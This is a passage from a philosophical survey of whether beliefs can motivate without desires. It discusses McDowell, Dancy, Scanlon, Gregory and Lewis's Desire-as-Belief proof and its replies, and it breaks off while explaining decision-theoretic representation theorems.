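Sinhababu (2016), in *Virtue, Desire, and Silencing Reasons*, points out that desires can be just as hard to put into rules as a moral outlook. He couldn't write down rules that would rank everyone by how attractive he finds them, because many desires affect his reactions and they often conflict. Our moral outlook could be complicated for the same reason. McDowell can answer that an outsider would not understand what a kind person wanted without learning to see situations as she does, so complexity isn't the only problem. But this is a limit on how we can describe her desire, and two states can be distinct even if nobody can describe one without mentioning the other.

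### Two guests who know the same facts

The other woman at the party may know everything that Joan knows about the shy guest and still not be moved to go over. A Humean says that she lacks Joan's desire. McDowell says that she doesn't share Joan's conception of the situation, because only Joan sees the guest's being alone as a reason to go to him. In 1978 he denied that anyone could share a virtuous person's view of what a situation requires and see no reason to act. On his view, the two women don't share a neutral conception to which Joan adds a desire.

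If the only evidence for this difference is that one woman went and the other stayed, McDowell's explanation is circular, because he infers the conception from the action and then uses it to explain the action. But there can be other evidence. The woman who stayed may describe the guest as "the man by the bookcase", whereas Joan describes him as the man with nobody to talk to. McDowell also points out that a skilful description sometimes leads a person to see a case differently. Suppose a friend says to the woman who stayed, "Remember your first week here?" This tells her nothing new about the guest, but it may change how she sees him, and she may then go over.

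So McDowell can say that the women conceive of the situation differently without arguing in a circle, as long as the difference shows up in something besides who crosses the room. But Humeans can explain the same evidence. Sinhababu compares a hungry person looking at ripe strawberries with a kind person looking at a pedestrian who has broken a leg. Hunger directs attention to the strawberries, as kindness does to the pedestrian. The hungry person gets impatient with a slow queue, and the kind person with a phone that is slow to start when she is trying to call an ambulance. Seeing the fruit clearly makes the hungry person hungrier, and hearing the man moan makes the kind person keener to help. On this account, the question about her first week made the guest's loneliness vivid to the other woman, and so strengthened a desire she already had.

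McDowell would have more trouble with a case in which the two women noticed the same things, described the guest in the same way and had the same feelings about him, but only Joan went over. His answer, which he takes from Aristotle, is that a desire to do something else, such as carry on with a conversation she is enjoying, clouds the other woman's appreciation of what she sees. He thinks the desire stops her from fully achieving Joan's view of the situation, rather than holding her back once she sees it clearly. But if the only evidence that her view is clouded is that she stays put, the explanation has become circular again.

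### Whether a requirement silences other reasons

McDowell also argues from how virtuous people deliberate. Aristotle distinguished virtue from continence, the self-control of someone who has to overcome an inclination in order to do the right thing. McDowell thinks this distinction would be hard to understand if both kinds of people weighed the reasons on each side and acted on the stronger ones. He wrote in 1978 that the virtuous person doesn't weigh the dictates of virtue against other reasons at all, "not even on a scale that always tips on their side". When courage requires a man to stand his ground, he sees the danger as no reason to run away on this occasion, although he does care about staying alive. In McDowell's terms, the requirement has silenced the other consideration rather than outweighed it.

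Silencing looks like a problem for Humeans. If a man wants to live but wants even more to do his duty, his desire to live should still count for something in his deliberation. Sinhababu agrees that people often leave considerations out in this way, but he thinks desires can explain it. He imagines having to supervise an exam on the evening of a fun party. He could abandon his students, but he knows he is too responsible to do that. So he thinks of the party wistfully and doesn't weigh it as an option, just as he wouldn't if it were on another continent and he couldn't get there in time. On his account, we don't weigh an option when we know we won't pursue it, whether because of our circumstances or our other desires.

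He adds that immoral and imprudent motives can silence good reasons too. Many people believe that eating meat causes animals to suffer and that this suffering is bad, but go on eating it without weighing the suffering against their motives for eating meat. Longtime smokers may react with resignation when reminded of the dangers. If silencing works in both directions, it is not a special effect of perceiving what virtue requires.

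McDowell could object that these people still see a reason and merely ignore it, while the courageous man sees no reason to leave. The difference is real but subtle, because the courageous man still values his life. McDowell also says in a note that whether courage requires facing a risk depends partly on how serious the risk is compared with what is at stake. The danger has therefore already played some part in the man's thinking before it is silenced. This fits quite well with Sinhababu's explanation that the man stops treating running away as an option once it is settled that he will stay. Silencing may describe virtuous people well, but it gives us little reason to prefer McDowell's explanation of them.

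### Dancy and Scanlon

Nagel and McDowell both allow that ordinary desires sometimes produce actions, but in *Moral Reasons* (1993), Jonathan Dancy argues that only beliefs do. On his "pure" theory, to desire something is to be motivated to pursue it, so the desire can't also be what motivates. Dancy thinks that two beliefs are enough, one about how things are and one about how they would be if the agent acted. For example, if Joan believes that a guest is alone and that he would have company if she went over, the difference between the two motivates her to go.

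But someone who enjoyed seeing the guest left out could have both beliefs and be moved to keep other people away from him. The difference between the two situations doesn't determine which of them a person will try to bring about, and a Humean will say that a desire does. Dancy would reply that a belief can motivate by itself in one person and fail to do so in another, because conditions have to be right. Similarly, a match needs oxygen to light, but we say that striking the match lit it, not the oxygen. Perhaps Joan's good nature is a condition of this kind, which allows her beliefs to move her without being part of what moves her. But if her good nature includes caring whether other people are comfortable, it is hard to see how it differs from what Humeans call a desire.

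Pigden also complains that Dancy gives little positive argument for his theory. He quotes Dancy's own remark that he has "said little in favour of the pure theory", and says Dancy relies instead on Nagel's argument, which Pigden thinks he has refuted. A desire can't explain why someone was motivated if "desire" means the state of being motivated, as it does for Dancy. But Humeans use the word for a standing disposition that a person has before she acts.

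In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon divides thirst into an unpleasant dryness, the belief that a drink would relieve it, and the person's taking this relief to be a reason for drinking. He thinks that once she takes the relief as a reason, no further element called "desire" is needed to move her to drink. More generally, he thinks that to want something in the usual sense is to have one's attention keep turning to considerations that seem to count in favour of it.

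Scanlon supports this with Warren Quinn's example of a man who has an urge to turn on every radio he sees, though he sees nothing good about doing so. The urge would explain his movements, but it would not make sense of them as ordinary desires do. Scanlon thinks this is because nothing strikes the man as a reason to turn the radios on. This is a good objection to the idea that a desire is only a disposition to act. It is less effective against Sinhababu, who thinks that desires also affect pleasure and attention. He can agree that people who want something take themselves to have reasons to pursue it, but say that they do so because they want it. Scanlon describes the experience of wanting well, but it is compatible with the desire explaining the apparent reason or the reverse.

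Scanlon also admits that something can still seem like a reason to a person who has judged that it isn't one. Someone may keep looking eagerly at new computers while believing that he has no use for one. He is then moved by how things seem to him, not by what he believes. Scanlon's account therefore supports the view that a conception of the situation can motivate better than it supports the view that beliefs can.

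### Bromwich on beliefs of every kind

Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, argues that every belief can motivate without a separate desire. This avoids the problem that moral beliefs might seem suspicious if they were the only beliefs with this power. She starts from the idea that believing something involves being disposed to act, think, feel and expect as if it were true. Her example is Margot, a researcher who supposedly believes that the flatback turtle is an endangered marine turtle. When a colleague asks whether she knew that flatbacks are endangered, Margot shakes her head. She later says she hadn't realised that any marine turtles were becoming extinct, and she isn't surprised to read an article that contradicts her supposed belief. Given these responses, it is hard to make sense of the claim that she believes it.

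Bromwich's example is good evidence that beliefs come with dispositions, but most Humeans already accept that. They think a belief disposes people to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if the belief were true. Bromwich has to specify that Margot has no desire to be dishonest or submissive, because if Margot wanted to mislead her colleague, she might well shake her head while believing that the turtles are endangered. What a person says because of a belief depends on what she wants. Inference and surprise seem to depend less on desires, but they aren't intentional actions. So the example doesn't yet include a belief that produces an intentional action without a desire.

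### Keeping the belief and losing the motivation

Michael Stocker described in 1979 how tiredness, despair or apathy can leave people less and less moved by things they still think good. Smith used this point in *The Moral Problem* against anyone who thinks that moral beliefs motivate by themselves. He says it is a commonplace that such conditions can remove a person's motivation and leave her evaluative outlook intact. Similarly, weak-willed people may fully appreciate the facts that used to move them and remain unmoved. If Joan comes home exhausted, she may still believe that she ought to call a lonely neighbour but have no inclination to do it. Since her belief remains without the motivation, the motivation seems to be something separate.

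Bromwich answers that Smith has only asserted that the belief is intact. People in these states say they still believe what they did before, but they may no longer fully believe it or fully understand it. She notes that clinical studies often find distorted thinking in depression. It is fair to ask for evidence, but her reply isn't very convincing about ordinary tiredness. Joan can still explain why she should call her neighbour, and will probably feel guilty tomorrow that she didn't.

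McDowell accepts that someone can fail to act on what she judges to be the better reason even when her judgment is unclouded. He denies only that she could see the situation as the virtuous person does, with opposing considerations silent, and still be moved by those considerations. He would say that the tired Joan does not see it this way, because the comfort of her sofa still seems to her like a reason to stay on it. This answer protects his account of perfect virtue, but the account does not cover most actual people.

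Dancy concedes more, which leaves him with a stronger position. He thinks some states can motivate by themselves without always doing so. Joan's belief might have been enough to move her on a better day, and tiredness might have prevented it from doing so this time. In that case Smith's examples refute the claim that moral beliefs always motivate, but not the claim that they sometimes motivate without help from a desire. Nagel and Friedrich can say something similar, because they describe what beliefs do in people who are thinking rationally.

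Humeans face a version of the same problem with depressed people who report strong desires but no motivation. If losing motivation while keeping a belief shows that the belief never motivated, the same reasoning should apply to desires, and no Humean would accept that. It is more reasonable to conclude that tiredness or depression can interfere with either. Listlessness therefore counts heavily against an unbreakable link between moral belief and motivation, but very little against the weaker view that Dancy defends.

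### Gregory on desires as beliefs about reasons

Alex Gregory accepts that only desires motivate, and argues in *Desire as Belief* (2021) that desires are beliefs. To want something, on his view, is to believe that you have a reason to bring it about. He compares desire with disbelief, as a review of the book in the journal *Mind* explains. To disbelieve something is to believe that it is false, not to have a special attitude towards it. Similarly, "desire" is his name for beliefs with a certain content. If Joan wants the guest to have company, then on this view she believes that she has a reason to see that he does.

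One of Gregory's arguments combines a premise that Humeans like with one that rationalists like. The first is that whenever people act, we can explain their action by a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. The second is that beliefs about our own reasons can also motivate us, since their purpose seems to be to guide action. If only desires motivate, and these beliefs motivate, then these beliefs must be desires. Gregory allows that a soldier may judge that he has most reason to charge the enemy and feel no motivation to do so, because the belief only disposes him to be motivated.

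The reviewer doubts that someone who finds Gregory's conclusion surprising will accept both premises. Suppose Cassandra asks Kunal whether he wants to help at a soup kitchen. He says he is exhausted and doesn't much want to, but thinks he has most reason to help, so they should go. His belief seems to move him, while his desire seems too weak to do so. Gregory can reply that people often say they don't want to do something when they mean that they also want *not* to do it. If the kitchen had closed early, Kunal might even say later that he had wanted to go. The reviewer thinks he would be using "want" in the broad sense that covers anything that moves people. In that sense, Gregory's first premise is easy to accept but no longer supports his claim about desires in the narrower sense.

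Gregory's other main argument is that desires make actions rational. If Vernon wants a milkshake and Jordan doesn't, it makes sense for Vernon to get one, even if they would enjoy it equally. A bare disposition to get milkshakes would explain why Vernon goes to the counter but not why going there is sensible. A belief that he has a reason to get one would explain both. The reviewer replies that desires may make actions intelligible without making them rational. Someone might want a latte much more than she wants to spend the money on food for a homeless person. We can understand why she buys the latte, but it doesn't follow that buying it is the rational choice.

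Animals and infants are a problem for Gregory because they seem to want things without having beliefs about reasons. He replies that a belief about reasons is a state with a certain role. It responds to reasoning about means and to beliefs about what is good, and it produces motivation and further beliefs of the same kind. Human desires play this role. Many animals have states that only approximate it, so those states are desire-like but not quite desires. The same could be said of infants. This is consistent, but it means that a hungry baby doesn't literally want milk, or wants it in a different sense from an adult. Sinhababu, by contrast, would explain human and animal motives in the same way wherever behavior and experience allow it.

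Unwelcome cravings raise a different difficulty. A smoker who is trying to quit may be sure that he has no good reason to smoke, and crave a cigarette anyway. Gregory can reply that the smoker's beliefs conflict. Beliefs can be "recalcitrant", as Gregory points out, persisting even when we reject them on conscious reflection. For instance, someone may sincerely say that women and men are intellectual equals and still find himself acting as though they were not. The smoker might likewise have a stubborn belief that he has a reason to smoke.

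This explanation works less well for the reviewer's example of a thirsty man who looks at a vat of creamy red paint. The paint reminds him of a strawberry smoothie and he feels strongly drawn to drink it, though he knows it is paint and would taste awful. If his desire is a belief, he believes both that he has a strong reason to drink the paint and that he has none, and he doesn't seem that confused. Gregory might say that the man is thirsty but has no desire to drink the paint. The reviewer finds it more natural to say that he does have a desire, and that it resembles an optical illusion, because the paint *appears* worth drinking even though he doesn't believe it is.

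McCormack's *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity* (2023) defends this alternative, on which desires are appearances of value. Gregory had argued that his own view better explains how desires respond to evidence. McCormack replies that desires respond less than Gregory thinks. When the smoker learns more about lung disease, we expect his beliefs about his reasons to change, but we aren't surprised if his craving doesn't. If cravings were beliefs, we would be systematically mistaken to treat the two so differently.

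The appearance view would still be anti-Humean if such appearances could move people without a separate desire, but on this view motivation would come from a way of seeing things rather than from a belief. Gregory's view makes the more definite prediction that a person's desires should change as her beliefs about her reasons do, since he takes the strength of a desire to be the weight she gives to the reason. David Lewis tried to prove that a closely related thesis about goodness cannot continue to hold through this kind of change.

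## What decision theory proves about desires tied to beliefs

Lewis's 1988 paper *Desire as Belief* (Gregory's later book has the same title) begins with a philosophy department choosing between two job candidates. Neiss is an old friend of yours and good company. Meane is neither, but is slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would be good, all things considered. An anti-Humean says that your belief moved you to act against your desire. Lewis replied that you also had a "cold" desire to hire the best candidate, and that cold desires can move people even without the enthusiasm you felt about Neiss.

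An anti-Humean could accept this and say that the cold desire was your belief about what would be good. The desire's strength should then rise and fall with your confidence in the belief. Lewis argued that in a rational person it can't always do so. His argument is not aimed at Gregory's view, because Gregory measures a desire's strength by the weight of the reason, not by the agent's confidence.

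### Credence, desirability and learning

Decision theorists describe a rational agent's state of mind with two functions. C gives her credence in each proposition, from 0 if she is certain it is false to 1 if she is certain it is true. V gives each proposition's desirability, which is roughly how much she would like it to be true.

Lewis used Richard Jeffrey's version of the theory, in which the desirability of a proposition is an average. If A could come true along with E or without it, then

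V(A) = V(A and E) × C(E given A) + V(A and not-E) × C(not-E given A).

Suppose Joan is deciding whether to go over to the guest, and thinks there is a 0.75 chance that he will enjoy talking to her. If she values that outcome at 1, and bothering a man who wants to be left alone at 0.2, the desirability of going over is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.8. Christian Piller argues in *Doing What Is Best* that Humeans and anti-Humeans can both accept this rule. The rule specifies how to combine the values of outcomes but does not specify where those values come from.

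When an agent learns only that E is true, her new credence in any proposition X should be her old credence in X given E. This is called conditionalisation. Jeffrey also allowed for evidence that changes her credence in E without making her certain of it.

### Lewis's proof

According to the Desire-as-Belief thesis, for each proposition A there is a proposition that A is good, written Å, such that for every rational credence function

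V(A) = C(Å).

Desirabilities therefore have to lie on a scale from 0 to 1, as credences do. In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out that the order of the quantifiers matters, because the thesis assigns a proposition to A and says that the equation holds for that same proposition however the agent's credences change. They also quote Lewis as treating a necessary link between belief and desire as equivalent to a single state that plays both roles. So Lewis's argument also applies to such states, called besires, if their strength is supposed to match the agent's credence that something is good.

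Lewis's simpler proof, from 1996, uses the case in which the agent learns A itself. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, set it out in roughly these steps:

1. Before she learns A, V(A) = C(Å), by the thesis.
2. After she learns A, her credence in Å is her old C(Å given A). The thesis must still hold, so her new desirability for A is C(Å given A).
3. Learning that A is true doesn't change how desirable A is. This assumption is called Invariance.
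4. Therefore C(Å) = C(Å given A).

Invariance follows from Jeffrey's averaging rule if the agent's values for fully specified outcomes stay fixed. V(A) is then the average value of the outcomes in which A is true, weighted by her credences given A. Conditionalising on A doesn't change those weights, so it doesn't change V(A) either.

The conclusion is a problem because C(Å) and C(Å given A) can easily differ. Let A be the proposition that the guest has company this evening, and Å the proposition that his having company is good. Joan doesn't know whether anyone will join him, or whether he is lonely or enjoying the quiet. The host then tells her that when the guest spends a whole evening alone, he usually wanted company badly. This moves 0.1 of her credence from the possibility that he has no company and doesn't need it to the possibility that he has none and needs it.

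| | Before the remark | After the remark |
|---|---|---|
| He has company, and this is good | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| He has company, and this is not good | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| He has no company, and it would be good | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| He has no company, and it would not be good | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| C(Å) | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| C(Å given A) | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Before the remark, C(Å) is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, and C(Å given A) is 0.3 divided by 0.5, Joan's credence that he has company, which is also 0.6. After the remark, C(Å) is 0.7, so the thesis implies that V(A) is 0.7. But the thesis and Invariance together imply that V(A) equals C(Å given A), which is still 0.6. Joan has done nothing irrational, so if Invariance is true, rationality can't require her desires to fit the thesis.

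Ordinary conditionalisation has the same effect. If Joan started with the credences in the first column and learnt only that A or Å was true, C(Å) would rise to 0.75 and C(Å given A) would stay at 0.6. Hájek and Pettit add that requiring desirability only to be close or proportional to credence doesn't help, because the gap can be large. If Joan learnt instead that A and Å were not both true, C(Å) would be about 0.43 and C(Å given A) would be 0.

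Lewis allowed for trivial exceptions, such as an agent who is already certain about everything relevant. Arló-Costa, Collins and Levi reached a similar result in *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (1995), although Bradley and Stefánsson note that the 1995 argument also relies on Invariance.

### Whether anti-Humeans need the thesis

None of the anti-Humeans discussed so far said that V(A) equals C(Å), and they can reply that they don't need to. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, calls this a common response to Lewis and lists Ruth Weintraub and Daskal among the philosophers who deny that the thesis is a plausible form of anti-Humeanism. Lewis said he was arguing against only "one sort of opponent".

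Bradley and Stefánsson go further, arguing that the thesis isn't really anti-Humean because it describes rational people's desires, not what desires are or what produces them. They quote Smith, who says a Humean can accept that rationality requires certain beliefs and desires to go together. So even if the thesis were true, Joan's desire might be a separate state from her belief. If it is false, her belief might still have produced the desire without fixing its strength by this equation.

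But Lewis's result should not be dismissed too quickly as a refutation of a view nobody holds. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, regards the thesis as the most natural way to express an anti-Humean idea in decision theory, which would let each side use the other's arguments. If the thesis fails, anti-Humeans need another way to say how strongly a person who is 60 per cent sure that something is good should want it.

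Piller suspects that the argument proves too much. It doesn't depend on what "good" means, so it would also seem to show that a rational egoist can't be required to want what she believes is good for her. Even decision theorists would struggle to say that a rational agent must want what she believes is best by their own standard. Piller thinks any plausible theory of rationality must allow for a reflective person who deliberates correctly and wants to do what she concludes is best. This is a good reason to look for a mistake in the argument, though it doesn't identify one. The reflective person might also want what she judges best overall even if the strength of each desire doesn't always equal her credence that its object is good.

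In *Desire, belief and expectation*, John Broome (1991) proposes a different equation, on which a rational person desires something to the degree of goodness she expects from it. If G_i is the proposition that the world is good to degree i, then V(A) is the sum, over all degrees, of i × C(G_i given A).

Suppose for simplicity that the world is good either to degree 1 or to degree 0, and that when the guest has company, the world is good exactly when Å is true. Expected goodness given A is then 0.3 divided by 0.5, or 0.6. It is still 0.6 after the host's remark, because the remark affected only the possibilities in which the guest has no company, which the average excludes. Joan may still become keener to go over, since the remark may make his being left alone less desirable. She chooses by comparing the options, so her motivation to bring A about can increase while the desirability of A stays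 the same.

Broome thinks both sides can accept his equation. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), a draft of Bradley and Stefánsson's paper, quotes him as saying that the two sides disagree about whether people's desires ultimately determine how good a world is. The draft also shows that Broome's equation follows from Jeffrey's averaging rule once we sort possible worlds by how desirable the agent finds them and call these levels of desirability degrees of goodness. Because the equation can be derived this way, it is easy to accept but doesn't show whether Joan's beliefs gave rise to her desires.

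Williams points out another limitation, which is that the beliefs that shape desire in Broome's version are about the goodness of complete outcomes. Anti-Humeans often want to explain how someone is moved by believing that a particular act, such as giving money to charity, is good. The equation itself may also have a problem. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, shows that it can be combined with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases.

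Huw Price suggested V(A) = C(Å given A), which also gives 0.6 in both columns of the table. According to Campbell, Lewis replied that this amounts to V(A) = C(G given A), where G is the proposition that something objectively good happens. That view implies that all rational people aim at the same ultimate good. Lewis didn't try to refute it, but he wanted to know whether belief could be tied to desire without this implication.

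### Desire in causal decision theory

Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek accept that Lewis's argument works for desire as Jeffrey measures it, but they think Lewis chose the wrong measure. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take both it and an open box containing a small sum. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if she predicted that you would take it alone. Taking only the closed box is good news, because it suggests that you are about to be rich. But your choice can't change whether the million is there, so taking both boxes gets you the small sum as well.

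Lewis thought that the first fact makes taking one box more desirable, while the second makes taking both more worth choosing. Byrne and Hájek find it odd to separate desirability from choiceworthiness. In *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997), they argue that an anti-Humean can escape Lewis's proof by adopting a version of causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about. The weights in the average are then the agent's credences about what would happen if A were true, rather than her credences given A. Learning that A is true can change these weights, so step 3 of the proof no longer follows. They add that an anti-Humean could instead say that the proof applies only to extremely idealised agents, or that decision theory can't express what anti-Humeans mean.

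Williams rebuilds the proof for causal decision theory. He gives the agent the credences she would have on supposing that A were true, instead of having her learn A. Supposing A a second time changes nothing, so the desirability of A stays the same. The thesis then implies that supposing A doesn't change her credence in Å. To get a contradiction, Williams has to say more about what supposing involves.

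Many causal decision theorists base these suppositions on the agent's credences about which causal hypothesis is true. If she is certain of one, supposing A gives her the same credences as conditionalising on A, and Lewis's contradiction arises again. Such agents are unusual, but the thesis is meant to hold for every rational agent. Williams gives a similar argument for agents who know the objective chances.

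The thesis is consistent with one version of causal decision theory, which bases the weights on what the agent thinks would happen, understood in terms of ordinary counterfactuals. But Williams argues that following this version leads to bad choices. Suppose you can have one Smartie now, or play a game in which a coin is tossed many times. If it lands heads every time, you go to hell, and otherwise you get two Smarties. Some theories of counterfactuals imply that the coin wouldn't land heads every time. The possibility of hell then gets no weight, so you should play according to this version. Anyone who rejects those theories of counterfactuals has less reason to worry, but Williams has shown that causal decision theory by itself doesn't save the thesis.

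Williams thinks a better reply is to question Lewis's assumption that a rational agent stays rational however she redistributes her credence by conditionalising. He isn't convinced that someone can always take in new facts without changing her opinions about what is good.

### Letting the meaning of "good" change

Hájek and Pettit reject the assumption that Å stays the same when Joan's credences change. If "good" is like "here" or "mine", in that what it picks out depends on the state of the person using it, then "his having company is good" might express a different proposition after the host's remark, one in which Joan's credence is still 0.6. They therefore reverse the quantifiers and claim that for any pair of functions C and V, some way of assigning a proposition to each A makes V(A) = C(Å).

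Lewis had considered this version and called it "too easy". For any number V(A), we can usually find some proposition to which the agent gives exactly that credence, but that doesn't make it the proposition that A is good. Hájek and Pettit reply that established theories of ethics provide less arbitrary propositions. According to one kind of subjectivism, when Joan says that something is good, she is saying that she approves of it, so what makes her statement true depends on her own attitudes.

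This version blocks the proof, but it gives little support to the idea that beliefs alone can motivate. If believing that company would be good for the guest is believing that one approves of his having it, the belief is about a pro-attitude one already has. A Humean could accept that a rational person's belief about her own approval matches the approval. And if each person is reporting her own attitude, it is hard to see how two people can disagree about what is good. Hájek and Pettit reply that people who assume their minds work alike can still treat a difference in approval as a sign that somebody has made a mistake.

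Their proposal about "right" is more useful to an anti-Humean. A consequentialist may say that the right act for Joan is the one that maximises expected goodness, given her credences. Goodness can then be objective, and only what counts as right for her changes as she learns. But if Joan knows her credences and how good she takes each outcome to be, she can work out which act this is. Her credence that it is right will then be 1, while her desire to do it may be quite weak. So the proposal might explain why rational people want to do what they judge right, but it doesn't explain how strongly they want to do it, as the original thesis was supposed to.

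Campbell also questions Lewis's treatment of Å, but argues that Lewis contradicts his own principles. Campbell grants Invariance and defines H as the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains. It is trivially good that a good state of affairs obtains, so by the thesis V(H) = 1, and likewise V(not-H) = 0. By the averaging rule, the desirability of a tautology is therefore C(H). Applying the rule to A and not-A instead, and then conditionalising on A, gives V(A) = C(H given A). So by the thesis C(Å) must also equal C(H given A).

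If this is right, a rational agent's credence in Å is a conditional credence, and learning A can't change it. Campbell concludes that Lewis begged the question by drawing A and Å as regions that could grow and shrink separately, as the table above also does. But in an earlier paper Lewis had argued that no proposition can have a credence that always equals the credence of one proposition given another. Campbell answers that this would be a different argument against the thesis, and that its soundness is controversial. He is right on both points, but if the earlier result is right, Campbell has shown that the thesis requires a proposition that can't exist, which is another way to refute it.

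### Does learning that something is true change how desirable it is?

Bradley and Stefánsson think Lewis's mistake was to assume Invariance. On the standard interpretation of Jeffrey's theory, V measures how welcome it would be to learn that a proposition is true. A tautology is never news, so its desirability is constant, usually set to 0. By the averaging rule, V(B) × C(B) + V(not-B) × C(not-B) must then equal 0 for any proposition B. So as you become more certain of B, its desirability has to approach 0.

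For example, suppose surviving the day is 1,000 units better than dying. If you have an even chance of surviving, survival has a desirability of 500 and death −500. If you are 99.9 per cent sure of surviving, survival has a desirability of 1 and death −999. Once you are certain, survival has a desirability of 0. Bradley and Stefánsson note that this fits how people react to news, since few people are excited to hear that they will survive the day. It also resembles Socrates's view in the *Symposium* that people desire only what they don't already have.

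Throughout the example, surviving was 1,000 units better than dying, and only the zero point moved. Bradley and Stefánsson agree that the ranking of possible worlds need not change. But the Desire-as-Belief thesis compares desirabilities with credences, so it needs a scale on which certainly bad outcomes are at 0 and certainly good ones at 1. If those two points stay fixed and the agent's values for complete outcomes don't change, learning A does not change V(A). Denying Invariance therefore seems to work better if desirability is news value than if it is measured on the scale the thesis requires. In *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, Stefánsson notes that Jeffrey and the decision theorist James Joyce accepted a claim that implies Invariance, so Lewis's assumption was not unusual.

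Lewis defended Invariance by appealing to possibilities specified so fully that they include the truth about what is good. He imagined a case in which pain is the only good and everyone is about to be in terrible pain. On his view, we should value this case highly because it includes the hypothesis that pain is good, even though we are almost certain that the hypothesis is false. Since such a case already settles what is good, learning more can't change its value. Bradley and Stefánsson object that each possibility would then have to specify whether it is itself good, and they see no reason for an anti-Humean to accept propositions that specify their own value.

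Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, show that the thesis and Invariance can both be true if Å is purely about values and the agent's credences about facts and values are independent. The first column of the table fits this description because each entry is a credence about A multiplied by a credence about Å. If Joan then becomes 0.8 confident that the guest will have company and learns nothing about values, both C(Å) and C(Å given A) stay at 0.6. But whether it is good for him to have company depends on facts about him, such as whether he is lonely. Bradley and List suspect that the thesis is least objectionable when it applies only to complete descriptions of the facts. This restriction avoids the contradiction, but it excludes most of the beliefs that lead people to act in situations like Joan's.

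Even without Invariance, the original thesis faces a counterexample from Bradley and Stefánsson. Your friends Ann and Bob fall overboard, and you are almost certain that saving each of them would be good. Saving both seems about twice as desirable as saving one. If desirability equals credence, your credence that saving both would be good must then be close to 2, but credence cannot exceed 1. To avoid this, your credence that saving Ann would be good would have to be no more than 0.5. With six friends in the water, it could be no more than about one in six.

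The 2015 draft argues that the thesis gives "twice as desirable" a clear meaning, which it might otherwise lack, by fixing the ends of the scale. Saving both is twice as desirable as saving Ann if you are indifferent between certainly saving her and a gamble with an even chance of saving both or neither. Some people might not be indifferent, but it is hard to believe that indifference is irrational. The example works because a credence measures how sure you are that an outcome is good, not how good it is. Saving both friends can be much better than saving one even if you are equally sure that each outcome is good.

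An anti-Humean can avoid this by allowing degrees of goodness, so that V(A) is the average of the possible degrees, weighted by the agent's credence that A is good to each degree. Bradley and Stefánsson think this version is consistent with decision theory, but only if the propositions about degrees of goodness change their content as the agent learns. This is close to Hájek and Pettit's proposal and has a similar problem, because an anti-Humean who accepts it still has to show that beliefs, not desires, cause these changes.

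### Preferences that come from motivating properties

McDowell's idea that Joan is moved by what stands out to her doesn't depend on an equation between desirability and credence. Franz Dietrich and Christian List's *A Reason-Based Theory of Rational Choice* (2013) presents a formal theory that can represent something like it. In this theory, only some properties of an agent's options motivate her at any time. She compares options by their motivating properties, using a fixed ranking of sets of properties. Her preferences can therefore change when different properties come to motivate her, even though the ranking doesn't change.

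Suppose Joan can go over to a guest who is alone, which would give the guest company, or stay by the drinks table, which would be fun. She ranks giving company above fun, and fun above having no motivating property. If only fun motivates her, she prefers to stay, because going over has no property that motivates her. Once giving company motivates her as well, she prefers to go, because she ranks it above fun. Her preference changes even though her ranking doesn't, and she may have known all along that going over would give the guest company.

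Dietrich and List derive the ranking from two main conditions. The first is that an agent is indifferent between two options that have the same motivating properties. The second is that her preference between two options doesn't change when a property that neither option has starts to motivate her. They prove that if she also meets a technical condition on which properties can motivate her at the same time, a single ranking of property sets accounts for all her preferences. The theory doesn't equate the strength of a desire with a credence, so it isn't another reply to Lewis.

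A Humean may say that the fixed ranking is itself a desire. It helps determine what Joan does, and it is not one of her beliefs about the party. Someone else could be motivated by the same properties but rank an option that gives a lonely guest company below an option with no motivating properties. She would prefer to leave him alone. This seems to be the difference Humeans describe when they say that Joan wants the guest to have company and the other person wants him left out.

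This is a natural way to describe the two women if "desire" is meant in the broad sense. But the ranking doesn't move Joan by itself. When the fact that the guest is alone doesn't motivate her, she stays by the drinks, even though she ranks giving company above fun. The ranking is at most a disposition to prefer one thing to another when both matter to her. It might also represent her judgment about which considerations are more important. If she would change that judgment on hearing a good argument against it, an anti-Humean could reasonably call it a belief.

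Dietrich and List's theory shows that someone's preferences can change systematically while her beliefs about the facts and her ranking of considerations both stay fixed. It doesn't settle whether Joan's ranking is a desire or a judgment, or whether a property needs an earlier desire to start motivating her.

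## What choices can reveal about beliefs and goals

Decision theorists traditionally infer Joan's credences and desirabilities from her preferences, which many of them understand as dispositions to choose one thing over another. They can learn little from a single choice, since Joan may have crossed the room to comfort the guest or to get away from someone boring. Perhaps only one combination of beliefs and desires would fit a complete record of her choices, including those she would make in other circumstances.

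### What a representation theorem proves

Frank Ramsey (1926), Leonard Savage (1954), and Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker in the 1960s all proved results, called representation theorems, that seem to let us infer an agent's beliefs and goals from her choices. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, give the typical form. If an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, there is exactly one probability function and one utility function on which she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. The conditions include transitivity (if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C) and others that are more technical.

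Ramsey's method shows roughly how one set of preferences can yield both credences and utilities. Suppose Joan doesn't mind whether she wins a prize on heads or on tails. An observer can conclude that she thinks the two equally likely, and can then use the coin to measure how much she wants other things. If she is indifferent between talking to the guest and letting the coin decide whether she dances or washes up, the utility of talking is halfway between the utilities of dancing and washing up. Once the observer has enough utilities, he can use them to measure her credences about other things, such as whether the guest is lonely.

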